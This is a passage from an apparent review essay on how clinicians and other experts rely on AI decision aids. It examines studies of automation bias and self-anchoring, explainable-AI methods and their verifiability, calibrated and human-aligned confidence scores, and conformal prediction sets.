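It is still an inference that experts consider fewer hypotheses or reinterpret ambiguous findings to fit the verdict. The protocol for Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the scoring as a way to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. The scoring covered alternative diagnoses and contrary evidence, so a narrower search should lower the score. But a doctor who searched widely and then trusted the model's wrong answer could also lose marks. The brain scan results are similarly ambiguous. A reader who came to see a harmless vessel as an aneurysm would have given a higher rating, but so would a reader who still thought it harmless and deferred to the AI. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking readers to describe each feature before and after seeing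 the verdict.

The shift of responsibility has the least direct support. Van Zyl argues that errors of commission and omission both imply an inappropriate transfer of responsibility to the machine, but this means inferring a motive from a mistake. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That would fit the theory, but the mammography experiment did not vary accountability.

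Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which makes special faith in computers a doubtful explanation. Anchoring and shifted responsibility remain possible explanations, because a doctor can just as easily anchor on a confident colleague's opinion or hand the decision over to that colleague.

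### The expert's first opinion as an anchor

An expert who has already reached a view may hold on to it too firmly. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi et al., 2026) examines four studies of medical diagnosis, including MRI, ECG and X-ray reading, with a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 percent of decisions, but as in the earlier example of 100 cases, this includes decisions where the clinician would have given the same answer anyway. The paper therefore also measures influence, defined as a system's capacity to change the user's mind. X-ray reading had the highest influence index of the four, at 0.27.

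The main problem in the MRI study was self-anchoring, in which clinicians keep a wrong first answer when the AI is right. The framework compares the odds of this with the odds that they usefully switch to the AI's answer. The MRI ratio was 6.94, where 1 would mean that the two were equally common. For example, 124 failures to switch and 20 useful switches in 1,000 decisions would give about that ratio. A designer who looked only for overreliance would have missed this problem. However, the four studies covered different tasks and users, so the results do not show that radiologists are generally more stubborn about MRI scans than about X-rays.

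Skilled quiz players also erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, though they rarely did either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, worked with AI systems that were 30 to 80 percent accurate. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were correct 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 percent. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7 percent of opportunities, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9 percent.

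Some effects were much larger than these averages. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10 percent. When only one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5 percent, even though the other AI's correct answer was on the screen. Siding with two opinions out of three is reasonable, but it shows how an AI's agreement can stop people from looking for a better answer.

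The low overreliance rate also leaves out most experts who were undecided. In about half of the cases, teams had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3 percent of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. Adopting a wrong answer counts as overreliance only if the team's first answer was right. A quiz team with no answer has little to lose by using the AI's, but an undecided doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis may give up the chance to order another test or ask a specialist.

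The tournaments also gave players protections that a doctor with an oracle-style aid may lack. Players committed to an answer first, could argue with human teammates, had two AIs that could contradict each other, and learned from round to round which systems to trust. By the final rounds they were better at choosing between conflicting AI answers. The result is good evidence that experts do not always overrely on AI, but Gor and colleagues warn that a trivia competition may not reflect the pressures of medical diagnosis.

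### A clinic trial with no detectable shift

The most important contrary evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report that included their history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with staff help, or not to use it. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it.

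To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues trained a program on 876 of the doctors' notes to tell which patients had used PreA. It did little better than guessing. They also compared the notes on history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, and found no significant difference in any. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

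The trial is evidence against the fear that busy doctors will copy whatever a chatbot gives them. It had real patients and real time pressure, which the experiments with planted errors lacked. But the researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it into the notes. PreA also listed evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, so its report was less like an oracle's verdict than the suggestions in the mammography experiment were.

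The study could also have missed a subtler influence, because the separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments were based only on the number of each in a note. If a doctor had replaced one diagnosis with another from the chatbot, the count would have stayed the same. The program that read the full text might have detected such changes if they were widespread, but probably not if they were occasional.

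The specialists and the chatbot seldom disagreed. Their diagnoses matched in 66.7 percent of cases, and they disagreed in at most 5.7 percent of cases on any part of the record that the researchers compared. In the remaining cases the doctor's notes were missing. If the doctors would have reached the same diagnoses anyway, their notes would have been nearly identical whether they deferred completely to the chatbot or judged entirely on their own. The doctors did seem to value the suggestions, since 63 of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The researchers planted no errors and did not single out cases where PreA was wrong, so the trial cannot show how often doctors would have followed a bad suggestion.

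### Measuring the effect in practice

None of these studies combines an aid's natural errors, real consequences for patients and a record of what the expert would have decided alone. A hospital could come close by running the software on every patient but showing doctors its verdict in a randomly chosen half of cases. Once the true diagnoses were known, researchers could compare doctors who saw the verdict with doctors who did not. The difference in cases where the software was wrong would measure the harm from wrong verdicts, and the difference in the other cases would measure the benefit from right ones.

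The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that seeing a right verdict raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points and seeing a wrong one lowers it by 40. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, doctors gain 2.75 points on average (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 40). If it is wrong in 30 percent, as in Dratsch's last 40 mammograms, they lose 8.5 points. The break-even point is an error rate of about 11 percent. A trial would need to measure benefit and harm at the error rate the software has in practice, because doctors may trust an aid more when it is seldom wrong.

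Researchers plant errors partly because natural ones are scarce. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Any tendency to overlook unflagged cancers was therefore too small to cancel the gains, but these totals do not show how readers did on the cancers that the software missed. The AI group had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including those that surfaced later. If software missed one in five, a trial of 100,000 women would contain about 160 such cancers, 80 in each half.

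Researchers could learn more from so few cases by logging each decision. The log should show when the verdict appeared, which images or test results the doctor opened before and after it, and whether the doctor changed a draft diagnosis. It should also include the doctor's first opinion, but asking for one may make doctors think harder than usual. To test for this, researchers could ask for it in a random sample of cases and compare the doctors' final decisions with those in the other cases.

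## The case for explaining each prediction

A confident verdict can draw an expert towards a wrong answer, and one remedy is to show the reasons behind it. Researchers in explainable AI, who develop such explanations, have long hoped that experts who see the reasons will catch the errors. Suppose software reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A doctor who sees only that result can compare it with her own reading, but she can't tell whether the software had good grounds. An explanation might show that the result depended on a letter printed in the corner of the film, in which case she knows to discount it, or on a cloudy patch in the left lung, which she can then examine. She could then decide how far to rely on the software for this patient, instead of going by its general record.

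This claim is about explaining single predictions to the people who use them. Developers also use explanations to inspect a model, and that benefit is easier to show. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. A visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death, so the model could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. A developer needs to discover this only once, while a doctor who relies on explanations to catch errors has to examine one for every patient, usually in a hurry.

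### How explanations work

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a prediction. For a patient in intensive care, the software might attribute 9 percentage points of the predicted risk of death to low blood pressure and 15 to a priest's visit. For text, it usually highlights the influential words.

An image heatmap shows how much each region of a picture affected the model's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a program blacks out a small square of the image, runs the model again, and records how much the score for the model's answer changes. It repeats this across the whole image and colours each region by how much the score changed. On a mammogram, the strongest colour might fall on a small white mass.

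Software can also retrieve similar past cases. It might show a doctor assessing a sore throat the case of an earlier patient with the same fever and swollen glands, whose swab was positive for strep. The doctor can then judge whether the two patients are alike in the ways that matter.

A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a program judged false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. According to its rationale, the claim misrepresented a quotation stating that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

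Many explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A language model can write a medically sensible reason for a diagnosis even if that reason played no part in producing it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. Feature attributions have a similar weakness. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, reporting on a talk by Ulrike Luxburg, notes that SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods, can give very different explanations of the same prediction. SHAP can describe a simple model correctly, but in a large neural network it averages over so many interactions between features that its scores may mean little.

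How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the doctor wants to know. If she is checking whether the model relied on the letter in the corner, an unfaithful explanation could hide that it did. But an explanation that points her to a real cloudy patch helps her judge whether the patient has pneumonia, even if the model reached its answer another way.

### Explanations of wrong answers

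The main objection is that people find explanations persuasive whether or not the prediction is right. Early experiments could not detect this problem because the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, while people who saw the AI's predictions with explanations were right 75 percent of the time. The explanations may have given people a better understanding, or just made them agree with the AI more often, which would have raised their accuracy to 87 percent if they had always agreed.

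To separate these possibilities, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

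On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88 percent. Both groups therefore did better than either people or the AI alone (complementarity). The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was the same on the LSAT questions.

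Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious that participants learned to be sceptical. Replacing the AI's highlights with passages chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy, which suggests that badly made explanations were not the only cause of the poor results.

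These participants were crowd workers, and experts might be better at spotting a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heatmaps on the chest X-rays. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

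Heatmaps have not added much to good predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants who saw feature contributions, similar past cases or figures on the model's performance all detected between 60 and 62 percent of infections. They did far better than with a standard clinical rule, but the performance figures worked as well as the explanations, so the title overstates what this comparison shows about explanations.

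### When an explanation makes checking easier

Some explanations reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose how much effort to spend. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation will change this choice only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch, and many explanations don't. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients, a user checking the total must still estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as much work as starting from the photograph.

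Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, because checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last experiment, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

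These results make overreliance look less like a fixed bias. They also suggest a reason for the drop in checking effort that researchers associate with automation bias. An expert may stop checking because it takes too much effort for what it usually turns up. A simulated maze is a favourable case, though, because anyone can tell whether a path crosses a wall.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the route, the user can trace it in seconds. Computer scientists call such a proof a certificate, which can take a long search to find but is quick to check. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, since there may be another.

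Most explanations offer nothing comparable. Highlighted words show which parts of a review influenced the model, but a reader still has to decide whether the review is positive. No explanation lets anyone verify today that a defendant will commit another crime. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. All five results in which the explanation allowed verification achieved complementarity. Only three of the other 24 achieved it, and in those three, people did as well with just recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stricter test would have someone else classify the explanations before the experiment.

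The two accounts are compatible because verifiability concerns what a person could establish with an explanation, while the other concerns whether they will make the effort. A doctor might be able to confirm a rationale by reading 40 pages of old notes, yet reasonably decide not to.

### Whether an explanation adds usable information

When an experiment finds no benefit from explanations, the explanations may have been poor, or the participants may have had nothing left to learn. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to tell the difference in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They first estimate how much anyone could gain by making perfect use of the information available for each decision.

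In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1 point, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A doctor who knew nothing about the individual patients would do best to order no biopsies, for a total of 50 points. Suppose also that perfect use of the scans would identify a group of 40 patients, 32 of whom have the disease. Ordering biopsies for this group and leaving the other 60 patients alone would score 32 + 30 = 62 points. Perfect use of the scans therefore adds 12 points, or 0.12 per patient. These patient numbers are hypothetical, but Guo and colleagues obtained about the same value per patient from real chest X-rays and hospital records.

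The second step is to collect people's unaided decisions and estimate how much of this value those decisions already capture. If doctors' own decisions already contain the information needed to score 61 points, even a perfect explanation can add only one point. The third step is a randomised experiment that measures how much the explanation helps. Its result is easier to interpret once researchers know how much improvement was possible.

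Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from most explanations, because an explanation that a program computes from a scan and a prediction contains no information beyond what is already in them. But real doctors are not ideal reasoners, and a heatmap might draw their attention to a shadow they had missed. Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes this as "unlocking" information already in the case.

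The method gives a plausible reason for Bansal's results. On both sets of reviews, most explanations contained almost no useful information that people's unaided judgements lacked. Bansal's team could have run this check first and predicted that explanations would not help much. In the hotel-review study, by contrast, people had plenty of room to improve because they were so poor at spotting fakes unaided. Heatmaps of influential words raised their accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps of random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit cannot have come from the information the heatmaps gave about the review. Since the AI was far more accurate than the participants, anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy.

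Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful even if it does not help the user verify the prediction. For example, a note that the model performs poorly on blurred X-rays does not help a doctor check whether a patient has pneumonia, but it may lead her to give more weight to her own examination. This is a sound objection to strictly requiring explanations to be verifiable. It does less to weaken the practical advice to prefer verifiable explanations, since a doctor who has learned that the model is unreliable still needs another way to reach the right diagnosis.

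### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Large language models have made detailed rationales cheap to produce, so researchers can now test them on experts. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
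- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

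Their figures give this conclusion little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30 percent of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they followed it 25 percent of the time if the accompanying text was otherwise correct and 31 percent if it was not. The reasoning therefore did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. It did make them more willing to accept some correct diagnoses. They accepted these 94 percent of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 91 percent when it was right, so even if they checked the reasoning closely, its mistakes did not visibly reduce acceptance.

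Part of the gain may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had the advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so being more willing to agree with it would have raised their scores, as in the hotel-review study.

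When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's ranked list was wrong, radiologists still followed it between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

The verifiability account fits these results fairly well. A rationale can point a radiologist to a feature of the scan, but several diseases may produce that feature, so confirming that it is there does not confirm the diagnosis. The account based on the effort of checking is harder to apply, because the experiment did not measure how long the radiologists would have needed to check each step.

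### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

A fact-checker can often verify an answer by reading a source. Warren and colleagues gave 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

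| Explanation shown | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The small differences in how often people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance, but the way people reached their decisions did change. Those who had an explanation opened fewer documents, presumably because it gave them a summary. Participants said they used the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

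Both accounts can explain why the rationales did not improve reliance. People could already verify many claims by opening the documents with one click, so a rationale could make checking only slightly easier. Under the decision-theoretic test, the documents also differ from an ordinary explanation because they give the participant new facts.

Warren and colleagues go further and conclude that access to evidence enables people to evaluate AI output successfully. This is plausible, but every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Participants still used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts. Those who said they trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence, so the people who most needed to check may have been the least likely to.

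### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen's three experiments come closest to testing whether the usefulness of an explanation depends on the task. The participants were all university students, paid for each correct answer. In the first two experiments, they had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape.

In the first experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, either a heatmap or a rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence did not rise when they saw the answer, but it rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

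The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students. Students without AI solved 25 percent of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 54 and 61 percent. Heatmaps, rationales and probabilities for each option gave no significant advantage over the AI's answer alone.

The third experiment used LSAT questions and gave a very different result. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues had selected the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six of them.

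| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This is the best evidence among the 2026 studies that explanations can help people catch errors. Students agreed with ChatGPT-5 more often when it was right and also corrected it more often when it was wrong. If its rationales had only been persuasive, students would have corrected it less often. Their accuracy also exceeded the AI's 60 percent. The numbers are small, however. Each group gave 80 answers to questions that the AI got wrong, so the improvement from 27.5 to 47.5 percent represents 16 more correct answers. Even with the best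 explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Both accounts can explain the contrast with the visual puzzles after the fact. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a student can compare a written rationale with the text line by line. Checking a verbal rule about shapes takes more effort because the student has to translate it back into the picture. But neither account clearly predicted the contrast, since a stated rule such as "each row adds one triangle" should be much easier to check than to discover. The puzzle rationales may have failed because they were poor. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, and Cohen's team had to supply the counts in some prompts. The experiments also used different AI models, which may partly explain the difference between tasks.

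The expert-written rationales are harder for the verifiability account to explain. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal's earlier LSAT experiment, where they had not improved accuracy over confidence scores, and Fok and Weld had classed them as not allowing verification. ChatGPT-5's rationales worked better on the same kind of question, so whether people can verify an answer cannot depend on the task alone. One possible reason for the difference is that Bansal's team had shortened the expert arguments to two sentences at most, which may have removed steps readers needed in order to check them. Researchers could test this by giving people right and wrong answers with each kind of rationale, and measuring how long they take to check the argument and how often they judge it correctly. If those measurements predicted which rationales reduced overreliance in a new group of people, designers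 could use the two accounts before building an aid.

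## The case for showing uncertainty and withholding weak predictions

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation is to check, and in Bansal's experiment with beer reviews, people did as well with a score alone as with both. Suppose a pathologist is fairly sure that a tumour is of one type, and software names another. If the software is right 95 percent of the time in such cases, she should probably change her mind, but if it is right 55 percent of the time, she might order another test. Without that figure, she cannot weigh the software's answer against her own. The same reasoning suggests that software with only weak grounds for an answer should offer several possibilities, or none.

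### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has a disease, and let f(X) be the probability of disease that software computes from the patient's data X. The software is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = b) = b for every b. For example, if it assigns a group of patients an 80 percent probability of disease, 80 percent of them must have it. Developers can only approximate perfect calibration because they have limited data.

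The same definition applies to the probability that a diagnosis is right. In this hypothetical example, software diagnoses 1,000 cases at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | All cases | Routine cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 200 right (60%) | 75 of 100 right (75%) | 45 of 100 right (45%) |
| 80% | 240 of 300 right (80%) | 204 of 240 right (85%) | 36 of 60 right (60%) |
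| 95% | 475 of 500 right (95%) | 460 of 480 right (96%) | 15 of 20 right (75%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated over all cases, but on the hard cases its average confidence is 71 percent and it is right only 53 percent of the time. Its scores for routine cases are slightly too low, which hides this overconfidence in the overall figure. An expert who trusted the scores would be misled mostly on the hard cases, where she most needs help.

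Calibrated scores can also be useless. The aid in the earlier example of 100 cases was right 80 percent of the time. If it printed "80 percent" beside every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the expert would learn nothing about which answers to doubt.

### Confidence that conflicts with the expert's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfect calibration and a rational user may not be enough. They assume that a rational doctor becomes more willing to treat as either her own confidence or the software's rises. In the hypothetical example below, a doctor judges whether each of 450 patients has pneumonia and then sees the software's probability.

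| Doctor's first suspicion | Software shows 40% | Software shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 200 ill (30%) | 70 of 100 ill (70%) |
| High | 60 of 100 ill (60%) | 20 of 50 ill (40%) |
| All patients | 120 of 300 ill (40%) | 90 of 150 ill (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the software is calibrated. The doctor's suspicions are informative too, since 53 percent of the patients she flags are ill, compared with 43 percent of the others. But patients flagged by both her and the software are ill less often than patients flagged by only one of them. This could happen if both misread old lung scars as pneumonia.

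If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an ill one, the doctor should treat the groups in which more than half are ill. That means treating patients she suspects are ill when the software shows 40 percent, but not when it shows 60 percent. Few doctors would discover such a rule. The best rule that makes sense to her is to treat everyone except the patients in the top left cell. This gives the right decision for 290 patients, compared with 300 under the first rule.

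Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence scores human-aligned if this reversal never happens, meaning that a case is never less likely to be positive when both the expert's confidence and the machine's are higher. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the software separately for each level of the expert's confidence. When the doctor suspects pneumonia, the software would show 40 percent where it used to show 60, and 60 where it used to show 40. She could treat everyone above 50 percent and be right for 300 patients. However, the software would need her first opinion as an input, which most aids don't collect.

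In data from 471 Americans on four tasks, AI advice improved people's judgements on every task, but people with advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. This is weak evidence that alignment helps, since the tasks differed in other ways and calibration tended to be better where alignment was better. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also advise caution.

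*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it.

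In that comparison, the players' own evidence also differed between groups. In a cleaner test, another group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with recalibrated AI probabilities. They chose the best colour only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. Alignment may therefore matter a great deal, but recalibration, the available method of improving it, has so far helped little.

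Accurately warning an expert that the AI is unsure does not always lead to a better decision. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where it was low. Endoscopists may have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners who wrongly changed a decision to follow the AI tended to be unsure already, and the AI's assessment was often unstable in those cases. A low score could at least prompt an examiner to look for longer or take a biopsy.

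Showing uncertainty may also make experts uncomfortable, which is not necessarily a fault. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw a forecast's uncertainty felt less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. A designer who chose the display that made users feel most confident could therefore easily choose a poor one.

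### How conformal prediction works

Software can also express uncertainty by giving more answers. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing how many to show, so that the truth is among them at a chosen rate. The standard version, which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, needs a trained model and a held-out set of past cases with known diagnoses. It has three steps:

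1. For each past case, developers compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
2. They sort the scores and choose a threshold. With n cases and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
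3. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 percent.

Suppose the model gives a skin lesion a 52 percent probability of being a benign mole, 27 percent for melanoma, 17 percent for seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) and 4 percent for basal cell carcinoma. The software lists the first three. An oracle-style aid would show only the mole. If the model gave the mole 93 percent, the software would list nothing else, so the doctor can judge how uncertain the model is from the length of the list.

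A stricter target makes the lists longer. To reach 95 percent, developers would use the 95th lowest score. If that score were 0.97, the software would give the doctor a list of all four diagnoses for the first lesion, and the doctor would learn nothing from it.

The method guarantees that the true diagnosis will be on the list for at least 90 percent of new patients on average. It needs no assumptions about how the model works, but the new patients must be like the past ones, so a new hospital or a different camera can break the guarantee.

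The guarantee also applies only to how often the method succeeds over many patients, not to a particular patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example of a 95 percent set containing diseases B and D, and interprets it as a 95 percent probability that the patient has one of them. The guarantee doesn't support that interpretation, because the method may succeed less often for patients like this one.

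A method can also meet its overall target while performing poorly on a particular disease. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the lists could include the correct diagnosis for 870 of the 950 other lesions but only 30 of the melanomas. The method would meet its 90 percent target but leave melanoma off the list for 40 percent of the melanomas.

Small sets of past cases are also risky. The guarantee holds for any number of cases, but only as an average over all the sets developers might have drawn. With 19 past cases and a 90 percent target, the software has about a 1 in 12 chance of including the correct answer for fewer than 80 percent of new patients. With 99 cases, the chance is below 1 in 100. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases.

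Developers can try to set separate limits on the most dangerous errors, but these errors are rare and therefore hard to measure. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could certify a 5 percent limit on severe errors in two of three medical imaging settings, but could not certify a 1 percent limit in any of them. There were too few severe cases for even a flawless record to meet the 1 percent standard. A simple test at 95 percent confidence needs about 300 severe cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

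### Experiments with prediction sets

Conformal prediction can give a doctor a set of three possible diagnoses, but it doesn't provide a way to choose among them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts these sets with calibrated probabilities, for which decision theory defines the best use.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets make people more accurate. They recruited 450 people to identify objects in photographs flashed for about a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal sets, which varied in size. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three answers on all three tasks, scoring 59.1 percent against 55.4 percent on the emotions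 task.

The conformal sets were shorter on average, and people did best when a set had only one answer. Some of the benefit may have come from having fewer wrong options to consider. Cresswell's team did not test showing people a single answer instead of a list, which is the most important comparison for an oracle-style aid. On the emotions task, the model's top answer was right 67.2 percent of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with the sets.

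*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Its 600 participants labelled photographs from 1,000 categories with no AI help, one AI answer, ten AI answers or a conformal set. The single answers and lists of ten came with confidence scores. The researchers had altered many images with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which the model had not learned to handle. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

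| Images | Average set size | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

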